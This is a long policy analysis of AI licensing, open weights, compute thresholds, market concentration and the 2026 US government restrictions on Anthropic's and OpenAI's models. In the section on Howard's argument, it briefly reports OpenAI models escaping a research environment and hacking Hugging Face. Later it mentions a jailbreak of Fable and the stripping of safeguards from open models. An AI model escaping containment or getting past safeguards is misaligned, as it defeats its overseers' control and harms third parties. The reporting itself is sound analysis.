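Exempt firms may also have to meet the rules to keep customers. A hospital or bank that gets a safety report from a large developer may want one from a small developer too, and buy elsewhere if it can't get one. After European privacy law took effect in 2018, websites stopped using about 15% of their outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of what remained rose. That law also applied to small suppliers, so it doesn't directly test the effect of an exemption, but the shift shows that cautious buyers can favour large firms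 even when no official tells them to.

Investors care about what happens if a start-up succeeds. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of growing past the threshold, after which reporting would cost $5 million a year and reduce its value by $50 million. The expected loss today is $5 million. If the law instead required a licence, the agency refused one in five start-ups that passed the threshold, and a refusal destroyed $5 billion of value, the expected loss would be 10% of 20% of $5 billion, or $100 million, which is 20 times as much.

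Critics' argument that licensing deters new companies is weaker when it rests on paperwork than when it rests on the risk of refusal. Exemptions and subsidies can deal with the cost of forms, but they don't reduce the risk that an agency will refuse a license after a company has grown. To reduce that risk, the agency would have to publish its test early enough for developers to run it themselves before they spent the money.

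## Do limits on open weights and compute concentrate power?

Licensing could create a commercial problem for start-ups that an agency might refuse, but Jeremy Howard thinks it would create a worse one for the rest of society. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that licensing would leave a few organisations in control of the most powerful technology ever built, while everyone else used it on those organisations' terms. He wrote the essay as a critique of *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yo Shavit, who had helped write that paper, helped him strengthen the critique.

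### Howard's argument, step by step

Howard compares a model that can attempt nearly any task to a computer or a pen, and says nobody can make a pen that won't write a blackmail note. On this view, developers can't make the model itself safe, so they can comply with a law requiring safe models only by withholding the model and offering the public a filtered service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

People inside the company keep full access. They can retrain the model, study its internal workings and use it to build the next one, so Howard expects their lead to grow. Outsiders who want to compete would have to spend about $100 million building their own model, or steal one through bribery or blackmail. In his view, gaps in power this large have historically led to violence and subservience. He thinks it is safer to give everybody the full model, because most people would use it to create and protect.

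The first step of Howard's argument doesn't establish enough to support his conclusion. Nobody can guarantee that a car will never kill anyone, and regulators don't require that guarantee. A filtered service that stops most misuse still reduces the danger. But Howard is right that developers can't offer the same assurance for an open-weight model as for a closed one, even if both come from identical training.

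His point about full access has held up well. In August 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model, Astra, that it considered a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* The company's staff could use abilities that the public couldn't, but no licensing law had created this gap. Companies already keep their weights private for profit and security, so licensing would widen the gap mainly by stopping others from publishing rival models.

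Howard also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But Kahn reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a research environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face. If Howard replied that running a model in a test is a use, his proposal to regulate use instead of development would have to cover what companies do inside their laboratories.

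The last step, that wide access is safer, depends on whether defenders with a powerful model can keep up with attackers who have the same one. Defenders may keep up in software, where a repair can take hours. A vaccine takes much longer, and if a single attacker can start a pandemic, it doesn't help that most people have good intentions.

### Depending on a few models

Narayanan and Kapoor describe harms that don't require anyone to seize power. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay on their website AI as Normal Technology, they point out that thousands of apps already ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, so one security flaw could expose all of them. This dependence would get worse if only a handful of licensed companies could build leading models.

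When many organizations use the same model, they also repeat its mistakes. Suppose hiring tools each wrongly reject one in five good applicants. If five employers use tools that make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject a particular good applicant is one in 3,125. If all five use the same tool and it judges the applicant the same way each time, the chance is one in five.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about speech. The companies that supply most chatbots decide what people may discuss with the chatbots, and a chatbot's apparent opinions can influence its users. An agency with discretion over licences could add the kind of political pressure that broadcasters have faced.

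Open weights remedy some of these harms better than others. A user who dislikes an open model's refusals can change them, but many apps built on the same open model still share its flaws. Having several different models, open or closed, protects against shared flaws.

### A $100 million model for $1.2 million

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could enforce a licensing rule for long. Data centres could report customers who use a lot of compute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. As compute requirements fall, they argue, governments would need "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation to enforce the rule.

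Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two-thirds each year and the price of compute stays the same. Matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four.

The threefold rate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two- to sixfold. The research group Epoch AI published a best guess of tenfold in February 2026, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between two- and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt frontier development.

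| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after two years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $25 million | $6.3 million |
| Threefold | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| Tenfold | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Fiftyfold | $40,000 | $16 |

Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, which would lower the $1.2 million to about $430,000.

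A $16 frontier model is too uncertain to plan on. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers can train models to do well on the tests researchers use to compare them. Small developers may also gain less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the design behind today's chatbots needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in very small experiments, but 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. Developers also train some cheap models on the answers of expensive ones, a technique called distillation, so somebody has to pay for the expensive model first.

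Even the threefold rate is a serious problem for a fixed compute threshold. Training with 10^26 operations, the level in New York's RAISE Act, would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, at the chip speed assumed earlier for costs. Inspectors can find a building that holds 29,000 chips. Four years later, training a model with the same ability would take about 360 chips, which fit in a server room. Narayanan and Kapoor named Falcon as one of the best open models of 2023. Training it took 384 older chips and two months, and they put the cost below $1 million.

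If legislators leave the threshold at 10^26, it stops controlling that ability. To keep controlling it, they have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 × 10^24, and the law then reaches universities and small companies, and eventually homes. The home machine that would need 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations could match the resulting model with one year's work after about seven years of threefold annual improvement, or three and a half years of tenfold annual improvement. Barkley and Chinault's worry about the family server was wrong about SB 1047, but it is reasonable if legislators keep lowering the threshold to control the same ability.

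Some supporters of control agree. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) says governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips. To hold AI back for more than a few months, they would probably also have to restrict some AI research, perhaps by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Howard quotes Shavit's warning that exhaustive enforcement would mean policing people's personal computers, which Shavit called "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

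Governments could avoid most of this by controlling only the newest abilities. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that falling costs let small developers match older models but also let the biggest spenders build better ones. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can match the leader's present model after about four years if costs fall threefold a year, or two years if they fall tenfold, but by then the leader has a better model. A threshold that rises with the frontier would catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, without requiring inspections of universities.

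The drawback is that the government gives up control of each ability after a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor say such a delay is the most licensing could achieve, and they are probably right, but a few years could be valuable if people used them to fix software and stockpile protective equipment. The delay disappears if the leading developer publishes its weights, because everyone else can then skip the training, so people who want compute controls often want limits on open release as well.

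### Can a leaky rule still protect incumbents?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noticed in 2023 that critics who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it stifles competition, although each claim weakens the other.

Both can be true if the people who obey the rule aren't the ones it is meant to stop. A company that wants to sell AI to hospitals can't easily ignore a licensing law, because it needs a registered name, a bank account and customers who trust it, while a criminal needs only a copy of the weights. If 50 start-ups obey the law and five criminal groups don't, the law removes 50 competitors without stopping any of the criminals.

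A rule can also concentrate power before it fails. It may work for three years, while training is expensive, and in that time the licensed companies could sign up most of the customers and collect the data that makes their next models better. A national law might also stop American start-ups from publishing weights while Chinese companies went on doing so.

These replies defend the claim about competition but only part of Howard's claim about power. His list of people who would get the full models includes companies, governments, organised crime, anyone with a friend who has a copy, and anyone who downloads one from the dark web. If copies are that easy to get, the licensed companies have no monopoly on the technology. The people left out are those who obey the law. That is unfair and may be dangerous, but it isn't the return to a feudal society that he warns about, which could happen only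 if the controls worked.

### Concentration without a licence

Supporters of licensing reply that cost has already concentrated the AI industry. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates this score for each layer of the industry.

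| Layer | Index | Number of equal firms that would give the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models, on one platform | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |

One firm supplies about 86% of the specialised chips. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips, because nobody else has managed to build them. AI licences can't have caused this concentration, since there were none.

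Competition among model developers has increased by some measures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the concentration index for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, even though the cost of training leading models rose. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, went from no share to 13% in 18 months. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but the index is still above the antitrust agencies' current threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, and four firms hold 81% of the market.

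The table's index of 1,150 probably understates concentration, because it comes from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily switch between models, and large companies switch less. The Decoder reported that in a survey by Andreessen's firm, OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models. That share alone would put an index based on their spending above 3,100. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that open-model developers outside the top 20 increased their combined share from 20% to over half.

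At the frontier, the main barrier is the cost of compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). In 2023, Howard thought hundreds of companies could afford to train a frontier model, because even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest firms had revenue of $7 billion a year. Anthropic's spending in that one quarter was more than such a firm's annual revenue, though it covered more than training.

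Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They rent some of it to others. Epoch AI estimates most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

The $5 million compliance bill in the earlier example is one eight-thousandth of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year, so the cost of compliance isn't what keeps a new company away from the frontier. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of its compute requirements.

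But a licence would apply to model developers, and newcomers have recently done best in that part of the industry. According to Du's data, DeepSeek spent $5.4 million on training one of its models, while OpenAI spent $340 million on GPT-4.5. A rule that stopped a company like DeepSeek from publishing weights, or from selling to Americans, could reduce competition more than any compliance cost would. Scale explains most of today's concentration, but Howard is still right that a badly designed licence would add to it.

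### Who can use a free model?

Running the largest open models requires expensive hardware, even though their weights are free. The weights take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, and a common AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, running that copy all year costs about $228,000, which a hospital could afford but a household couldn't.

Most people would therefore use a large open model through a cloud company. They could choose among suppliers, which keeps prices down and makes it harder for any one company to cut them off, but they would still depend on the owners of the chips. Smaller models do run at home, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests falls by a factor of five to ten each year. New abilities are still expensive when they first appear.

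Public access to open weights also depends on developers choosing to release them. A company may release one model to take customers from a rival and keep the next one private. The old weights stay available, but they fall further behind as newer models come out.

Wide access can even help people who already have power. With 13 chips, a citizen can run one copy of the model. A government with 100,000 chips can run more than 7,600 copies and use them to read everybody's messages, so it gains far more from the same weights. Howard treats access to the model as power itself, but power also requires chips, data and people who obey orders. Limiting publication of the weights wouldn't solve this either, because a government with that many chips could train its own model.

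### The letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight model. It nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models and that the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible.

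On 24 July, technology companies answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their data, and let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own. It accepts that developers can't control weights after release, but argues that relying on a few closed models is also dangerous because each is a single point of failure. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

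The list had 77 organisations when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Many signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent them out, so a free model brings them more business. DoorDash and Uber buy AI and would like it to be cheap. Mistral, Meta and Andreessen's firm signed too. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla have a longer record of supporting open software for its own sake.

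Four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute signed a letter against concentrating AI in a few hands. They risk little by signing, because open weights threaten companies that sell access to closed models much more than companies that own data centres. Google does both. OpenAI signed the letter late. Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open models, and that closed developers stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

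Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement the company published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that it had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. He wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt.

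Amodei disagreed with the letter about defence. He wrote that in biology, a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years. He thought tests should settle such questions. This is a better answer than the letter's, because the letter's main evidence comes from software security.

The same test could still affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose two identical models can explain how to make a dangerous virus. The closed one may pass because its developer filters the answers and watches for suspicious users. The open one should fail because anyone can remove its filters. Howard predicted this result in 2023, and it would amount to a limit on open weights above a certain ability. The limit would be justified if the ability were real and hard to get elsewhere. If the agency set the ability threshold too low, the limit would give Anthropic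 and other closed developers an unearned advantage.

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, rejected any such agency. In August he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize" (both quoted by Kahn). He expected long queues for approval, and said China would gain an advantage because it wouldn't adopt the same limits. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes China would cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without that cooperation, an American test could stop American companies from publishing models while people downloaded equally dangerous ones from China.

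## What happened when the US government began holding back AI models in 2026?

By the time Sacks and Amodei had that argument in August, the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and delayed one of OpenAI's. Congress had passed no licensing law, and officials instead used their powers over military purchasing and exports. This gave critics of licensing an early chance to compare their warnings with events.

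### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The trouble began over the contract terms under which US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. These terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI could do for surveillance.

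On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without its restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

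Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on 26 March. On 27 August she issued a final ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, which relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The government has since backed away from that claim. Lin also found it hard to believe that Hegseth feared sabotage from a company he had just threatened to declare essential to national security.

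The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one on 25 September. That statute, from 2018, covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant hostile acts of deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its contract, and her reading fits the rest of the statute's list better.

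The Pentagon's practical argument is stronger than its memo. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise argues that an army can't depend on a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it may do, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells the Pentagon boots should have to stop using Claude for payroll.

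On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it. Lin's ruling on the other statute was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News.

All of this made people doubt the safety reasons that officials gave in June, even though none of it was about whether a model was safe to release.

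### A voluntary review

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an order on such models. Trump abandoned one draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China (Just Security). On 2 June he signed a milder version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

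Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model before the public gets it. So the total delay could be much longer than 30 days.

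The order calls this framework voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this limits only what officials may do under that section. A later clause preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its powers under another law.

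### How an export rule removed a product for everyone

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 it had just released to the public. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo.

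Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even a good nationality check might not have helped, because export law can penalise a company for accidental violations. If 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable and the check had stopped 99.9% of them, 100,000 would still have got through.

The Commerce Department needed no new statute because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets it require licences for exports of sensitive technology. Under export rules, giving such technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by private letter, without asking for public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it had used such letters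 to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global (2026)). Congress has exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

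Anthropic could have argued that the government had exceeded its powers. Users send Fable questions and get answers, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to people from everywhere.

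The department's best reply is that access does give away technology, because it makes distillation possible. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, called the government's legal theory plausible. The Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order on 23 June, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have settled the question.

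This method works only on closed models, because the export rules exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. For open-source advocates, the events of June were the clearest demonstration so far that users of a closed model depend on the government as well as the company. An official who thinks a model is dangerous would see that dependence as a reason to keep the model closed.

### What the government feared

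Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. David Sacks gave the fullest official explanation, as reported by Rozenshtein. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Sacks described the result as "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

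Anthropic replied that the supposed jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic and outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company admitted that someone would probably find one eventually.

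The government hasn't published its evidence, so nobody outside the dispute can tell who was right. Its general fear was reasonable, as OpenAI's models showed when they hacked Hugging Face a month later. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, so it had good reason not to exaggerate. But neither point shows that this jailbreak was dangerous.

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. By the figures in the earlier cost-benefit example, that delay cost about $5.2 billion and was worthwhile if the chance of a $10 trillion harm was above 0.26%. For a cyberattack that did $1 trillion of damage, the break-even chance would be 2.6%. A short pause could therefore have been sensible. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, withdrawing Fable prevented almost nothing, so the comparison with other models should have been central to the decision.

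### From Fable to GPT-5.6

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. His letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

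On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone but had changed the launch at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

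*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats GPT-5.6 as settling whether the government had singled out Anthropic. OpenAI received a request rather than an order, so it could in theory have refused. But two weeks earlier, the government had shut off a rival's product after the rival refused a similar request.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had read it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*)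 found that they revealed very little. In early November, the government declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework still appeared to be secret in early December.

### Which warnings came true?

Critics of licensing had warned that officials would have too much discretion, apply unclear standards, favour some companies and pressure others. The table separates what officials are known to have done from what people have inferred.

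| Warning | On record | Inferred or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | One department removed two models by private letter, with no review by other agencies | That a fuller review would have decided differently |
| Unclear standards | Officials classified the benchmark, kept the framework secret and left "trusted partner" undefined | How much the large companies know in private |
| Favouritism | Large companies saw the framework, while open-source developers mostly didn't | That officials approve friendly companies more easily |
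| Pressure on disfavoured firms | Lin found retaliation by the Pentagon and the president, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim | That the export letter was retaliation too |

The main evidence of favouritism is which companies have seen the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wants the framework published for this reason. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them months before release, while a small developer has to guess. In June, Just Security suspected that the largest companies would welcome such an arrangement as a barrier to competitors, as theories of regulatory capture would predict. But this suspicion is an inference about motive, and Anthropic and OpenAI both lost sales under the system.

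The lengths of the delays don't suggest favouritism. GPT-5.6's general release was delayed by at least 12 days, while Fable was off the market for 19. Anthropic suffered more because its customers were already using Fable, but according to Sacks, it could have avoided the order by cooperating earlier.

Some evidence suggests that the export letter was punishment. Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he was right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law as a weapon against the company, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the controls ended within three weeks, and OpenAI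 soon faced restrictions too. Officials may have been both frightened of the model and glad to hurt the company. Published standards would have made their motives easier to judge, because outsiders could have checked whether Fable failed a test that other models passed.

### Competing lessons

Ball calls the result a licensing system with no known requirements. He had favoured a milder approach that would have needed no new law. In an argument cited by the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier suggested that developers could agree to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a few weeks with each significantly more capable model before release. The June order resembles their idea, but it gave the central decision to an intelligence agency and made the test classified. Any voluntary scheme has the weakness that it stays voluntary only while the government has no easy way to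 punish a refusal.

Libertarians draw a broader lesson. The James Madison Institute had warned that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power", however good the intentions behind it, and the June order soon provided an example. The libertarian Cato Institute and the open-source advocates at EFF joined a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, although Anthropic sells closed models and supports regulation that Cato's allies dislike.

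Supporters of regulation blame the lack of a proper law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the June order the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. It warns that under the present system a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats.

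Officials have a national security reason to keep some of the test secret. If they published every hacking task, developers could train models to pass, and criminals might learn something too. But the government could still publish the abilities it tests for, the threshold, the deadline and how to appeal, just as a driving examiner can publish the rules and the pass mark without telling candidates which streets they will drive on. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the criteria should also cover changes made to a model after its main training and whether the developer plans to release the weights.

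### Would a licensing law have worked better?

The critics had predicted how a licensing agency would behave, but no such agency existed in June. Officials improvised with a law written for goods and technology that cross borders. Fable was removed without a published test, a deadline for a decision or a quick appeal, so its removal isn't evidence that these safeguards would fail. The case also involved only one administration, which was already fighting with the company, so we can't tell how much of what happened was due to the power itself and how much to the people who held it.

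The episode also cannot show that the safeguards would work. The 2018 supply-chain law defined risk, set a procedure and gave a right to go to court, but the D.C. Circuit still deferred to the Pentagon on national security. An AI licensing agency would make similar claims about hacking and biological weapons, and judges might defer to it too. The dispute over ABC's broadcasting licences also suggests that a statute may not be enough, since broadcast licensing has had one for almost a century.

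Libertarians can reasonably insist that a law should be safe even in the hands of officials they distrust. Existing export law doesn't meet that standard, and defeating a licensing bill wouldn't change it. Critics who want officials to have less discretion would therefore also have to ask Congress for reforms, such as a time limit on private export letters and a proper right to challenge them. Supporters of licensing have a similar problem, because a new statute wouldn't automatically replace the old powers. Unless Congress made the new procedure the only way to block a release, officials who lost an appeal could still send the company another export letter.

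## What did each side predict about open models, and what happened?

The export order that took Fable off the market in June 2026 didn't apply to open-weight models, and Congress has passed no law against publishing them. Developers have steadily released powerful open models since 2023. People on both sides predicted what would follow, and some of those predictions can now be checked.

### Ten predictions

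A prediction qualifies for this scorecard if a named person or organisation made it in 2023 or later and events could show it to be false. It counts as right if the result in the table's third column had happened by early December 2026, partly right if a substantial part of it had, and wrong if the deadline passed without it. It is not yet testable if it depends on a law that has not passed or evidence nobody has collected.

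The critics' predictions begin with two essays from 2023, one by Narayanan and Kapoor on their website AI as Normal Technology and one by Howard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made two more predictions in an open letter that accompanied Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Saxe (2026), a security researcher, made the last one in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*.

Among supporters of limits, David Thiel and colleagues, from Stanford and the child-protection group Thorn, wrote in June 2023 about AI-generated sexual images of children. That September, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that users could strip the safeguards from published models. In October, Anjali Gopal and colleagues published a study of whether open weights would give many people access to pandemic viruses. The other two predictions come from Matheny's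 2023 Senate testimony and Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos.

| Who | Prediction | What would count as true | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023 | Licensing would buy a few years at most | Abilities that a licensing law holds back spread within a few years | No licensing law passed | Not yet testable |
| Howard, 2023 | People would train large models together over the internet, so limits on compute would fail | Such a model comes close to the frontier | The method works, but on a far smaller scale | Partly right |
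| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Llama models would become the industry's most advanced, starting in 2025 | A Llama model leads the main rankings | None did | Wrong |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Closing American models would only put the US at a disadvantage | China gains after Washington limits open release | China leads in open models, but without any such limit | Not yet testable |
| Saxe, 2026 | Wide access to AI hacking abilities would probably help defenders more | Successful attacks don't jump once capable open models are out | Far more flaws found, no reliable count of attacks | Not yet testable |
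| Thiel and colleagues, 2023 | Abuse images made with open models would multiply | Investigators find many more and trace them to open models | They did | Right |
| Seger and colleagues, 2023 | Users would remove safeguards from open models | Cheap retraining defeats the refusals of later models | It did | Right |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Future open weights would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses | Novices succeed with an open model where they fail with the internet | Nobody has shown this for an open model | Not yet testable |
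| Matheny, 2023 | Free release would help America's rivals | A rival state gains a significant ability from an American open model | Chinese military researchers used Llama, with little visible effect | Partly right |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Mythos's hacking abilities would soon spread, perhaps with severe results | An open model matches Mythos within a year and serious harm follows | Similar abilities spread within months, but no disaster | Partly right |

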